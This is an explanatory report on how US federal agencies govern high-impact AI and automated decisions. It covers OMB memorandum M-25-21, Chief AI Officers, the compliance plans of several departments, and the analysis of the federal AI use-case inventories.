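# How government agencies oversee consequential automated decisions

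## What counts as a consequential automated decision and who sets the rules

Government agencies use software to help decide who gets a benefit, a visa or a federal job, whose tax return an auditor opens, and which address the police visit. A consequential automated decision is one that software makes or materially shapes and that has a legal or otherwise significant effect on a person. The software may be a statistical model trained on old case files, a language model, or a set of rules written by programmers. In the United States, the main rules for federal agencies come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that directs how agencies use AI. Its current memorandum, M-25-21, dates from April 2025. Canada scores each system with a questionnaire, while the European Union and some US states have passed binding legislation.

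### A flagged benefit claim

In a hypothetical case, a woman receives a monthly disability payment from a federal agency. She moves house and changes her bank account in the same week, and the agency stops her payment on suspicion of fraud.

Software can affect that decision at several points. A model trained on past fraud cases can score her claim, say 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. A program can rank the week's claims by score, and if investigators have time for only 200 files, the ranking determines which claims they examine. A language model can summarize her file for the investigator, who may never learn of the letter explaining her move if the summary leaves it out. The system can recommend a step, such as suspending the payment or asking for documents. It can also make the decision itself, stopping the payment once the score passes a threshold.

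A person signs off in every version except the last, but the signature is weak evidence of how much the software influenced the decision. An official who has four minutes per file and sees "suspend" on the screen probably relies on the software more than one who reads the whole file before looking at the score. Under M-25-21, the full safeguards apply when the software's output is "a principal basis" for the decision. The scope of that phrase is in dispute, as FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) shows for recruitment.

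The rules apply to a use case, meaning an agency's use of AI for a particular purpose, rather than to a product. OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a reply to public comments on an earlier memorandum, gives the example of a text-summarizing system. It needs very different tests depending on whether it summarizes news articles or applications for veterans' benefits.

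It also matters that the woman's payment comes from a federal agency. OMB declined commenters' request to extend its safeguards to states and localities that run federally funded programs. M-25-21 likewise covers only AI that federal agencies, or others acting on their behalf, develop, use or acquire.

### Guidance, executive policy and statute

Three kinds of text bear on the fraud model, and they differ in who must obey them.

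The AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards agency within the Commerce Department, published it in January 2023 for organizations of any kind. It sorts the work into four functions:

- **Govern:** set policies and make particular people responsible. This function runs through the other three.
- **Map:** establish what the system is for, where it will operate and whom it could hurt. For the fraud model, that would include honest claimants who move often.
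- **Measure:** test the system and track the results, for instance by counting how many flagged claims turn out to be genuine.
- **Manage:** act on the risks found, up to withdrawing the system.

Some commenters wanted OMB to write NIST's framework into its 2024 memorandum. OMB instead set its own baseline and encouraged agencies to add NIST's practices to it. M-25-21 does not name the framework, though the two overlap a good deal. An impact assessment covers much of what NIST calls mapping, and testing and monitoring are forms of what it calls measuring. Still, M-25-21 does not require agencies to follow NIST's framework, and following it is not enough to comply with M-25-21.

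An OMB memorandum is executive policy that binds agencies. When OMB released a draft of its 2024 memorandum for comment in November 2023, one commenter doubted that OMB had the authority to make agencies stop using non-compliant AI. OMB cited two recent statutes and its older power to set government-wide policy on information technology. Asked to enforce the memorandum by making budget approvals depend on compliance, OMB said it had several ways to oversee agencies and would not commit in advance to using that one.

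OMB memorandum M-25-21, Vought's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), is also binding only in a narrow sense, because it governs agencies' own conduct and creates no rights for the public. If the agency skipped its impact assessment, the woman would have no legal claim under the memorandum. She would have to rely on other law, such as the constitutional guarantee of due process or the statute that governs her benefit.

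The two statutes appear as notes in title 40 of the U.S. Code. The AI in Government Act of 2020 requires OMB to issue a memorandum on agencies' use of AI and to update it every two years for ten years. Within 180 days of each version, every agency must publish either a plan for complying or a written determination that it neither uses nor expects to use AI. The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 requires OMB to have agencies keep inventories of their AI use cases and publish them as far as law and policy allow.

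Neither act contains the safeguards. Congress required a memorandum and named its topics, including best practices against discriminatory effects, but left the content to OMB. A new administration can therefore rewrite the safeguards without a vote in Congress, though the law still requires a memorandum and compliance plans. The 2022 act requires the yearly inventory for only five years, into early 2028, after which the inventory would rest on executive policy unless Congress renews the requirement. The provision that OMB cited in 2024 for its power to halt non-compliant AI also expires, in December 2027.

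These are the main texts, but there are many others. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counted 94 government-wide AI requirements in federal laws, executive orders and guidance as of July 2025.

### From Executive Order 13960 to M-25-21

The American rules begin with Executive Order 13960, issued in December 2020, during President Trump's first term. The order, the White House's *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government* (2020), set principles for federal AI outside defense and national security and started the AI inventories. Congress passed the AI in Government Act the same month and gave OMB 270 days, until September 2021, to issue its memorandum, but OMB did not issue it until March 28, 2024.

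That first memorandum was M-24-10, Young's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It also carried out President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump rescinded that order on January 20, 2025, and three days later ordered a revision of M-24-10. M-25-21 replaced it on April 3, 2025.

Most of the earlier policy remains in place. Agencies still name a Chief AI Officer, publish compliance plans and inventories, and apply minimum practices to their riskier uses of AI, though they may waive a practice for a system in writing. In IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use procurement standards*, Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, called the new policy "a refinement and iteration of what was already in place."

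The changes mostly loosen the earlier rules. M-25-21 replaces M-24-10's separate categories for AI that affects rights and AI that affects safety with one category, high-impact AI. M-24-10 required agencies, where practicable, to let people opt out of the AI in favor of a human, but M-25-21 keeps the opt-out only for pilot projects. (The woman in the example might have gained nothing from the old rule, since OMB allowed an exception for AI used solely to detect fraud.) The new list of practices omits the duty to notify people harmed by a decision, and the Chief AI Officer's duty to promote equity is also missing. Officials at "the lowest appropriate level" may now accept a system's risks. M-25-21 also removes some uses from the list that agencies must presume to be risky. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that the list no longer includes election infrastructure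 or copying a person's likeness without consent.

M-25-21 still appears to be in force in December 2026. The July 2026 White House list of OMB memoranda shows no amendment or replacement, and in late August the government's personnel office was still applying M-25-21's test to AI in hiring. The closest thing to an addition is OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which covers contracts for language models and expires after two years unless OMB extends it. According to GAO, OMB must next update M-25-21 by April 3, 2027.

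### High-impact AI and the seven minimum practices

M-25-21 classifies AI as high-impact if what it produces is a principal basis for a decision or action that has a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on any of several interests. Those interests are:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy;
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs;
- access to critical government resources or services;
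- human health and safety;
- critical infrastructure or public safety;
- strategic assets, including classified information.

Vought's memorandum also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including detecting fraud in government services. An official who thinks a listed use does not meet the definition must document that and notify the Chief AI Officer.

High-impact AI and consequential automated decisions only partly overlap. Much high-impact AI, such as software that moves a robot arm, makes no decision about a particular person. Some consequential automated decisions also involve no AI as M-25-21 defines it, because the memo excludes systems whose behavior is defined only by human-written rules. If the agency had stopped the woman's payment under a hand-coded rule that suspends payments after two changes of details in one week, she would be just as short of money, but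 none of the AI safeguards would apply.

For every high-impact use, agencies must carry out seven minimum practices:

1. Test the system before deployment, under conditions that reflect its expected use.
2. Complete an impact assessment, a written analysis of the system's purpose, data, likely effects and safeguards.
3. Monitor performance and harmful effects once the system is running.
4. Train the people who operate it and assess their work.
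5. Provide human oversight, intervention and accountability.
6. Offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
7. Seek feedback from users and the public, and use it.

Each agency's Chief AI Officer oversees its AI use, tracks the high-impact cases and may grant waivers. OMB writes the rules, collects the agencies' reports and can ask for the reasoning behind a classification. Inspectors general, the independent auditors inside federal agencies, have no special role under M-25-21 but keep their general powers to investigate. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits agencies for Congress. *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years* (Will, 2026) reports that GAO's strategic plan for 2027 to 2032 includes monitoring the government's use of AI.

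### The timetable and the order of the steps

Most of the deadlines run from April 3, 2025, the day OMB issued M-25-21.

| Due | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| June 2, 2025 (60 days) | Each agency names or keeps a Chief AI Officer |
| July 2, 2025 (90 days) | The two dozen largest agencies convene an AI governance board of senior officials |
| September 30, 2025 (180 days) | Each agency publishes a compliance plan, and again every two years until 2036 |
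| December 29, 2025 (270 days) | Each agency updates its internal policies and sets terms for using generative AI |
| April 3, 2026 (365 days) | Each agency documents the minimum practices for its high-impact uses, or safely stops those that do not comply |
| Every year | Each agency publishes its inventory |

The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to publish an inventory of individual uses, and the intelligence agencies are also exempt from the minimum practices. The memorandum does not cover AI that is part of a national security system. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) confirmed that all other agencies must publish an inventory each year.

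OMB's 2023 draft of M-24-10 proposed August 1, 2024, as the deadline for the minimum practices. After complaints that this was too soon, the final version gave agencies until December 1. M-25-21, issued after that date had passed, gave them another year. Some were still not ready by the new deadline, FedScoop reported in *OMB's AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies*.

For a single system such as the fraud model, the agency first needs a Chief AI Officer and a compliance plan, which settle who does what. It then enters the model in its inventory and decides whether the use is high-impact. If it is, staff test the model and write the impact assessment, and a reviewer inside the agency who did not help build the model looks for gaps. A named official then reads the reviewer's comments and signs the risk acceptance, the decision to use the system despite the remaining risks.

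The agency may use the model on real claims only after that, and it must provide trained investigators, human oversight, continued monitoring and a way for people whose payments are stopped to appeal. The Chief AI Officer may waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. If the agency cannot meet a requirement and has no waiver, it must stop using the model. OMB can call for the records at any stage, and an inspector general or GAO can open its own audit.

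## Assigning responsibility and writing the compliance plan

Before anyone tests the fraud model, the agency must decide who may classify it, who may approve it and who may switch it off. Under M-25-21, the Chief AI Officer does some of this work, a manager close to the program accepts the risk, and a board of senior officials coordinates. The memo leaves much undecided. Each agency is supposed to settle the rest in its compliance plan, but the 2025 plans vary considerably in how much they settle.

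### The Chief AI Officer

The head of each agency chooses the Chief AI Officer. At the two dozen largest agencies, the officer must belong to the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of federal managers, or hold an equivalent rank. At other agencies, the officer must be at least grade 14 on the 15-grade General Schedule, whereas M-24-10 required grade 15. The officer must be senior enough to deal regularly with the deputy secretary, and the agency must tell OMB within 30 days if the officer is replaced or the post becomes vacant.

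Under Vought's memorandum, the same officer who encourages the agency to adopt AI also oversees compliance with the safeguards. The officer advises the agency's head on AI spending and keeps the inventory. The officer must also set up processes for deciding which uses are high-impact, for monitoring those systems once they run, and for independent review before an official accepts the risk.

The Chief AI Officer may not delegate the power to grant waivers, and can overturn a program's conclusion that a use is not high-impact. For example, the head of fraud investigations might file a note arguing that, because an investigator signs every case, the score is not a principal basis for stopping payments. The Chief AI Officer can reject that argument at any time, and all seven minimum practices then apply.

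Few Chief AI Officers do the job full time. Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, searched for the Chief AI Officers of 266 federal agencies and subagencies. They found 80 whose names were public in October 2024, 71 of whom also held another senior post. M-25-21 still allows this if the person has significant expertise in AI. The Department of Commerce's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025) lists Brian Epley as both chief information officer and Chief AI Officer. The chief information officers of Homeland Security and of Housing and Urban Development also hold both jobs, according to FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* (2025).

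The officers whom Wang and colleagues interviewed disagreed about the need for a dedicated post. Some thought the work at a small agency would not fill a full-time job. Officers at larger agencies saw the value of a dedicated post, since questions from Congress, auditors and the press can take up a part-time officer's attention. There is also a conflict of interest when a chief information officer has to police a system that he or she bought or built.

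Funding is also limited. Outside the Defense Department, agencies that asked Congress for funds for the officer's work in fiscal 2025 requested $270,000 on average. Twenty agencies asked for staff to support the officer, and nearly all requested one to nine full-time positions. Some agencies may pay for this work from their general technology budgets, as Wang and colleagues point out, so actual funding could be higher. Still, an office of that size probably cannot test a large department's systems itself and has to rely on what the programs report.

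### The governance board

Each of the largest agencies also needs an AI governance board. The deputy secretary, or someone of equal rank, chairs it, and the Chief AI Officer is vice-chair. M-25-21 requires the board to include the offices responsible for:

- information technology, cybersecurity and data;
- budget and statistics;
- legal counsel;
- privacy, civil rights and civil liberties.

When relevant, the agency's board must also include people from management, human resources, procurement, customer experience, program evaluation and the programs that use the AI. An existing committee can serve as the board.

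The mix of offices makes sense for a system like the fraud model. A lawyer would know whether the agency must warn a claimant before it suspends a payment, and the civil rights office might ask whether the model flags people with certain disabilities more often. But M-25-21 does not set how often the board meets or expressly give it power to approve or block a system, so agencies decide both for themselves.

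Agencies have given their AI governance boards different roles. At the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the director chairs the board. It reviews impact assessments, approves the phases of development and evaluates waiver requests, according to OPM's *AI Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025). Under the Department of Labor's *Compliance Plan Office of Management and Budget Memorandum M-25-21* (2025), the board meets every quarter to discuss policy and concerns, while the Chief AI Officer's staff handle individual systems.

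The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) promises that its AI board will meet at least twice a year. According to its *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025), the board will oversee "all major decisions related to AI." The department reported 271 AI uses in fiscal 2024 and expected the number to grow by 70 percent or more in a year. A board that meets twice a year cannot look closely at some 460 systems, so it will presumably set policy and review a few hard cases.

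### Who accepts the risk

Under M-25-21, "trained and accountable" officials at the lowest appropriate level should preferably approve high-impact systems for use, so neither the board nor the Chief AI Officer has to sign. A footnote encourages agencies to choose someone who answers for the program's results. For the fraud model, that could be the director of fraud investigations. She receives the independent reviewer's comments, but the reviewer cannot veto her decision. The memorandum also does not expressly let the Chief AI Officer overrule her once the agency has carried out the minimum practices.

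There are good reasons to have the director sign. She knows how her investigators use the score, and she can switch the model off without convening anybody. If something goes wrong, one person answers for it, whereas a large committee can spread the blame so widely that nobody does. The number of systems is another reason. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) counted 3,611 entries in the combined federal inventory for 2025. If every one needed central approval, the small offices reviewing them would either delay systems or approve them with little scrutiny.

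However, the director has targets of her own. If her superiors judge her by the fraud she catches, she gets credit for a sensitive model, while its false alarms harm honest claimants. She may also have no training in reading error rates, and she is badly placed to notice when another office's model flags the same people. A central reviewer can apply one standard across programs and has less to gain from any particular system.

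HHS has a different argument for centralizing, mostly about efficiency. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy* blames duplicated spending and poor sharing on "federated governance" among the department's divisions, which include the Food and Drug Administration and the agency that runs Medicare. HHS now wants a department-wide board to unify their AI work and streamline approvals. That could save money, but faster central approval would not necessarily be more careful.

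The conflict of interest seems the most serious of these problems, though it does not rule out local sign-off. An agency can let the fraud director accept the risk while other people classify the model, review it and hold the power to stop it. M-25-21 partly separates these roles by leaving waivers and the final decision on classification to the Chief AI Officer. The word "appropriate" also lets agencies have a more senior official sign for their most dangerous systems.

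The Department of Labor has used its discretion to require that its Chief AI Officer's office and the agency that wants a system agree on how to classify it. Without agreement, the department does not authorize the use. Veterans Affairs appears to have emphasized helping programs comply. In an internal email that the Department of Veterans Affairs (2025) released, Charles Worthington, then its Chief AI Officer, wrote that his office would refocus on making sure owners of AI uses understood and could meet the "streamlined requirements," and that weekly office hours for them would continue.

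### What a compliance plan must contain

M-25-21 itself calls for little more than a plan to "achieve consistency" with the memorandum. It names only one topic the plan must cover, how the agency will update its internal AI principles and guidelines, and OMB's template supplies the detail.

Labor and HHS organized their 2025 plans under nearly identical headings, which probably come from that template:

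| Part of the plan | What the agency describes |
|---|---|
| Driving AI innovation | Barriers to using AI, sharing of code and data, hiring and training |
| Improving AI governance | The governance board, internal policies, the inventory |
| Fostering public trust | How it identifies high-impact AI, handles waivers, carries out the minimum practices and ends non-compliant uses |

The 2024 template was more revealing, because it put pointed questions to agencies. Wang and colleagues reconstructed it from wording that kept turning up in different plans. (Eleven agencies had copied OMB's instructions into their plans word for word.) The researchers identified 18 items. Among other things, OMB asked agencies to explain:

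- how they would review each current and planned use to decide whether it needed the safeguards;
- how they would issue, deny, revoke and track waivers;
- what would keep non-compliant AI from reaching the public, and how they would shut it down;
- how they would document and check the minimum practices, and who would be responsible for them;
- how they would make the inventory comprehensive and keep it up to date.

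M-24-10 did not require agencies to answer every item, and their answers varied a lot in depth. The General Services Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs gave the fullest answers, while the Office of Government Ethics was among the agencies that wrote little.

Agencies published their compliance plans more reliably in 2024 than in 2025. All 24 of the largest agencies published a plan in 2024, 19 of them on time. In the fall of 2025, FedScoop could find neither a compliance plan nor the separate AI strategy for nine of them. Justice and NASA pointed to the government shutdown, which began the day after the deadline, and Justice said it would post its documents later. That left the public without a new plan from a department whose work includes criminal investigations and prisons. The Department of Justice's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10* (2024) was still available,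 but it covers the earlier rules.

### Five plans side by side

The table compares five departments. The entries for Labor and HHS come from their own plans. Those for the other three come mainly from FedScoop's survey of about 20 plans, with one detail about Veterans Affairs from the National Law Review. A dash means these sources lack the information, though the department's plan may well include it.

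| Question | Labor | HHS | Homeland Security | Transportation | Veterans Affairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who classifies a system? | The program's agency and the Chief AI Officer's office jointly, after policy offices review the findings | Divisions and the department identify candidates; detailed criteria still to come | The Chief AI Officer | The chief data and AI officer takes advice from a safety, rights and security committee | — |
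| Who reviews it independently? | Policy offices; an outside auditor checks compliance if the Chief AI Officer's office helped build it | No reviewer named | — | The same committee, which also reports to the governance board | — |
| Who can stop it? | The Chief AI Officer's office, if three months of work fail to fix it | The acting Chief AI Officer, with the officials who oversee the use | — | — | The Chief AI Officer |
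| How does it handle waivers? | Expects none; the Chief AI Officer's office would document any | Procedure still to be written | The Chief AI Officer consults the component's senior AI official, documents a risk assessment and reviews the waiver yearly | Records them in a central system | Had found no use that needed one |
| How does it keep the inventory complete? | Quarterly reports from every agency, with monthly coordinators' meetings | Procedure still to be written | — | Mandatory central repository | — |

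Some of these differences reflect the agencies' work. Homeland Security contains organizations as different as the Border Patrol and the Federal Emergency Management Agency, so it makes sense to involve an official from the component before granting a waiver. Transportation deals with vehicles and aircraft, so it suits the department to have a committee that considers physical safety as well as rights. Labor warns that it may be unable to disclose some training data because its Bureau of Labor Statistics collects survey answers under a confidentiality law. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Federal Housing Finance Agency, two financial regulators, reported no high-impact AI, so for now they may need only a brief account of how they would classify a future system.

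The gaps at HHS are harder to excuse because a department that influences medical care and pays for much of it has more reason than most to settle its procedures early. In September 2025 it did not yet have a waiver procedure, and work on one was due to run through fiscal 2026. That year ended on September 30, 2026, almost six months after the deadline for high-impact systems to comply with the minimum practices or stop. The plan also names no independent reviewer, although M-25-21 requires the Chief AI Officer to set up that review. Setting one up is feasible, since the State Department had already created an independent testing team by the time of its 2024 plan, according to Biometric Update's *Federal departments, agencies issue plans to implement OMB AI policy*.

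HHS's strategy fills in some of this. It commits the department to standard practices for high-impact AI, including testing before use, impact assessments, independent review and safe shutdown. It also promises tighter controls on high-impact systems than on others and plain-language summaries for the public "as appropriate." Possible measures of success include:

- the percentage of high-impact uses with completed assessments and independent reviews;
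- the number of public summaries of determinations and waivers;
- the average time to respond to or repair a problem;
- the number of corrective actions completed.

The first figure would be useful, but the strategy offers these only as examples. It does not specify who the reviewers would be, and it sets no targets or dates, so HHS could publish a completion rate of 40 percent and still comply with the strategy.

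Labor's plan is more complete, but it allows three months to fix a system that the Chief AI Officer's staff find noncompliant. The staff work with the program on the fix and order the system shut down if it cannot be made to comply. M-25-21 contains no such grace period, and the plan does not specify whether the system keeps running in the meantime. If Labor used something like the fraud model, people could lose payments during those three months because of a system the department already knew was deficient.

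Neither department's plan identifies the official who accepts a system's remaining risk, a role that M-25-21 strongly emphasizes. Labor comes closer, since it requires both the business owner and someone from the Chief AI Officer's office to sign the impact assessment. Their signatures record agreement on the analysis and the risk rating, but don't quite make one person responsible for going ahead.

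Having a full set of offices and procedures does not guarantee good governance either. Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (February 2025) reported that Homeland Security's inspector general had praised the department for appointing a Chief AI Officer and setting up working groups, but in the same audit had listed 20 areas where its AI governance needed improvement. By that fall, the department had at least produced the risk management framework it promised in its 2024 plan.

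### Plans that did not explain the inventory

Das and colleagues repeat a finding by Wang and colleagues that nearly half of the first round of plans did not explain how the agency would make its inventory comprehensive. Wang and colleagues scored 42 plans on 58 questions drawn from OMB's 2024 template, marking each answer "yes," "partial" or "no." Twenty-three agencies, or 55 percent, explained how their inventories would cover all their potential uses of AI. The other 19 make up the "nearly half," but some of them may have partly explained this, since it is unclear how the researchers counted partial answers here.

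The count is based on what agencies wrote, which may not reflect how thorough their inventories were. Still, the details suggest a weakness. Thirty-one agencies described a process for collecting AI uses from all their subagencies, but only 23 explained how they would make the inventory comprehensive. An agency can't learn what its offices leave out just by sending each one a form. For example, fraud investigators who think of their model as "analytics" rather than AI could omit it in good faith.

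Labor has a partial remedy. In addition to the quarterly reports, it requires a security review by the Chief AI Officer's office before anyone may deploy a new AI tool. Staff could compare the list of authorized tools with the reported uses and ask about any tool that no program has reported using. The plan does not commit them to this comparison, which would still miss any model that analysts had built themselves with ordinary statistical software.

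### How to tell whether a plan binds anyone

A plan can cover every heading in the template and change nothing. EPIC's *Federal Agencies Largely Miss the Mark on Documenting AI Compliance Plans*, a review of 31 plans under the 2024 memorandum by a privacy advocacy group, describes them as high-level, vague and "divorced from real use cases." It also complains of links to policies that the public cannot read. Four checks help to separate commitments from paraphrase:

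1. Cross out everything that M-25-21 already requires. What remains is the agency's own contribution.
2. In the remaining sentences, look for a particular office that has to act, and a date or event that obliges it to.
3. Find out what happens if that office fails to act, or if another office disagrees.
4. Look for the internal order that makes the duty binding on staff, and see whether the public can read it.

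HHS promises that its divisions will stop using any high-impact tool that misses the April 2026 deadline. This promise fails the first check because the memorandum already requires it. The promise to hold two board meetings a year passes the first check but fails the third, because there is no consequence if the board meets only once.

Labor's rule that a system cannot go ahead until the program and the Chief AI Officer's office agree passes the first three checks. It names both parties, applies whenever a program proposes a use, and blocks the system if they cannot agree. Evidence for the fourth check would be in the department's manual of internal policies, which binds all of Labor's agencies. In the plan, Labor promised to add the quarterly reporting duty and its other expectations for governing AI to that manual.

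## Listing the systems an agency uses

Most later safeguards start from an agency's inventory of its AI uses. An official can classify only the systems that somebody has reported, and testing, impact assessment and appeals all depend on that classification. M-25-21 applies to a fraud model whether or not anyone lists it. But if the investigators who use it leave it out of the inventory, nobody beyond their office is likely to ask for its test results, and an outside auditor may not learn that it exists.

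### From the call to offices to the public file

An agency begins its inventory by asking every office which systems it uses. At the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which reports through the Treasury Department, the AI governance team sent agency-wide requests in October 2024 and August 2025, according to a March 2026 GAO audit. The business unit that owns a system fills in the form. Under IRS policy, owners are to submit a new use as soon as managers approve resources for it, and to confirm or correct the entry at least once a year. The governance team's checklist for reviewing entries includes looking for sensitive details that the agency should not publish.

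For 2025, OMB told agencies to list AI in development, in pilots and in full use, along with anything retired since the previous inventory. This includes AI inside a larger product and AI that a contractor supplies. Offices that are unsure whether to list a system should include it. Apart from defense and intelligence, the main exception is basic and applied research, but it doesn't cover AI that significantly influences decisions about individuals. For example, an "experimental" fraud model should be listed if investigators already use it to rank real claims.

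The number of questions an office must answer depends on how far along the system is and how the agency has classified it:

| Type of entry | Examples of what OMB asks |
|---|---|
| Any use | Name, office, stage of development, whether it is high-impact |
| Pilot or deployed | How the agency obtained it, whether it involves personal information |
| Presumed high-impact, but judged not to be | A written justification |
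| Deployed and high-impact | Nine further questions, on testing, impact assessment, potential impacts, independent review, monitoring, operator training, fail-safes, appeals and public feedback |

Agencies had to send their 2025 inventories to OMB by December 22, 2025, and post a public version on their own websites by January 28, 2026. They could withhold a use where the law allowed it, such as under a Freedom of Information Act exemption. OMB ruled out some reasons for withholding, including preventing embarrassment and the argument that the public never deals with the system directly. If only some details were sensitive, the agency had to publish the rest.

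OMB then combined the agencies' public postings into one file on the code-sharing website GitHub, federal chief information officer Greg Barbaccia told FedScoop. The combined file makes the postings much easier to compare, but it can fall behind the versions on the agencies' own sites.

The public list can also be much shorter than the internal one. In June 2025 the IRS had 126 active uses on its internal list. GAO found that 65 of them were either sensitive or exempt research, so only 61, less than half, could appear in public.

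### Why reports of growth disagree

The combined federal inventory had 710 entries for 2023, 2,133 for 2024 and 3,611 for 2025. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* and Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) put the 2025 increase at about 70 percent, but Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* puts it at 105 percent.

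All three use the same 2025 total. Government Executive compares it with 1,757 uses in 2024, which appears to be an early count. The CIO Council, which brings together federal chief information officers, reported "over 1700" uses in its *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* (2024) as of December 16, 2024, the day submissions were due. OMB kept adding submissions after that, and its *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) lists 2,133 as of January 23, 2025. The 69 percent figure is better because the 105 percent figure compares an incomplete count for 2024 with a complete one for 2025.

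Even that probably overstates how much the government's use of AI grew. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, but its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's use of AI had not changed much. NASA had started to include research and development projects that it previously left out. Without NASA, the total rises from 2,115 to 3,186, or about 51 percent.

The definition of AI has also changed. According to GAO, agencies had to report every regression model in 2023, however simple, but not in 2024. An agency could therefore have removed a simple scoring formula from its list in 2024 while staff still used it every day.

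The 3,611 entries for 2025 include many AI systems that are not in operation. Roughly 9 percent had been retired, and Brookings found that nearly 60 percent of the uses with a known stage were still in pilots or earlier development. The totals give a reasonable idea of how much agencies disclose, but they are a poor measure of how many decisions AI affects, because a chatbot for employees and a model that screens every benefit claim each count once.

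### Commercial tools in a separate file

Some of the most widely used AI is missing from the 3,611 entries. In 2024, agencies marked whether each listed use was one of 19 common tasks for commercial software. For 2025, OMB moved these tasks into a separate file, where each agency states once whether it uses commercial AI for each of 20 purposes. These purposes include drafting documents, summarizing long reports, writing code and unlocking phones with facial recognition.

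This file can contain little information. The *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) from the U.S. International Trade Commission, a small agency, has a row for writing first drafts with AI. The row gives a "Y" for yes, the product name "M365 Copilot" (Microsoft's AI assistant for office work) and an estimate of 1 to 100 users. The file has no questions about what data employees put into the tool or who checks its output. Das and colleagues found that 37 of 45 agencies named Copilot in the government-wide file.

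OMB made the change on the grounds that agencies could not practicably write a separate entry for every use of ordinary office software. That is sensible for meeting notes but riskier for summaries of case files. OMB still requires an individual entry for any high-impact use, even one that relies on a listed product. But someone has to notice that the use is high-impact, and a caseworker who pastes a claimant's letters into Copilot may never think to report it.

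The main inventory still has 102 individual entries that use a version of Copilot, by Government Executive's count. The agency-level file makes it hard to measure growth in these tasks. The share of agencies reporting that they summarize long reports with commercial AI rose from 39 percent to 87 percent. Some of that increase is surely real, but agencies may also be reporting more because ticking one box for the whole agency is much easier than writing up each use.

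### Matching entries from one year to the next

A good inventory would let a reader follow a fraud model from pilot to retirement. The federal inventory makes this difficult because OMB's combined file for 2024 had no identification numbers, and 704 of the entries for 2025 lacked one. Das and colleagues had to work out which entries described the same use.

They compared entries only within the same agency. First they linked those with the same title, using the name of the office to separate duplicates, and those where one long title began with the other. That produced 1,162 pairs. They then scored the remaining combinations by how closely the wording matched, on a scale from 0 to 1:

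score = 0.72 × title + 0.20 × description + 0.08 × office

An algorithm picked the best set of one-to-one matches, and the lead researcher read the 186 pairs that passed a cutoff. The researcher accepted "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" and "Taxpayer 90" as the same use. Homeland Security's "Climate Change Assessment Tool" and "DHS Asset Assessment Tool" had a similar score but were clearly different. This step added 170 pairs, for a total of 1,332 pairs between 2024 and 2025.

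That leaves 801 entries from 2024 without a match. Some of these projects presumably ended without the required notice of retirement, while others may have been renamed, merged or split. The researchers could not tell which, so their results describe the systems that were easiest to trace.

### What changed in the matched entries

OMB cut its questionnaire from 62 fields to 36. The 2025 version has no question about whether the AI can act without a person's direct involvement, or about what the agency does when a system performs worse for some demographic groups. Questions about notifying people and letting them opt out are also gone, in line with the narrower list of practices in M-25-21. OMB added questions on operator training and fail-safes. It also reworded some of the old ones, which apparently helped reduce the share of entries that left out who developed the system from about one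 in five to under 3 percent.

Agencies reclassified some systems and so no longer had to answer the remaining safeguard questions about them. Of the 1,332 matched uses, 272 were in the riskier categories of M-24-10, "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting." Agencies put 228 of these in the new high-impact category and left out the other 44, about one in six. Brookings separately matched entries by agency and name and found that a similar share of the riskier uses, 85 percent, were put in the high-impact category.

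Agencies reclassified the 44 systems in two ways. They labeled 16 of them "presumed high-impact but not high-impact," which requires a written justification. They moved the other 28 straight to "not high-impact," a bigger change that requires no written justification, and 18 of those entries included no reason.

The written justifications are often not specific to the system. In the whole 2025 inventory, 110 entries carried the "presumed" label, including many that were new or had not been in the riskier categories before. Agencies gave reasons for 109 of them, but the researchers found only 69 distinct texts. The Justice Department used one sentence, which restates OMB's definition, for all 32 of its entries. An outsider can't tell from that sentence whether officials examined each system individually.

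Das and colleagues also looked for answers that vanished. They compared only questions that a use had to answer in both years, so that a change in the rules would not look like secrecy. The results depended heavily on the department:

| Question | Uses compared | Answers gained | Answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| What data does the system use? | 548 | 140 | 46 |
| Does it involve personal information? | 485 | 102 | 90 |
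| Does it have a security authorization? | 548 | 110 | 89 |

The Justice Department accounted for most of the gains in all three rows because it had left many of these questions blank in 2024. Veterans Affairs accounted for most of the losses, including 76 of the 90 missing answers about personal information. For example, its 2024 entry for the Care Assessment Needs Score listed the patient data behind the score, from laboratory results to social history, and named race or ethnicity, sex or gender, age, and socioeconomic status as inputs. Veterans Affairs left those fields blank in 2025, though nothing suggests the system had changed.

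Agencies can also change an answer rather than remove it. Hurricane Score was an Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) tool that rated from one to five how likely a noncitizen was to evade the agency. Its 2024 entry listed bias and false positives as risks. The 2025 entry listed only false positives and dropped country of origin from the demographic inputs. There was no explanation for either change, and a reader would need the older file to notice them.

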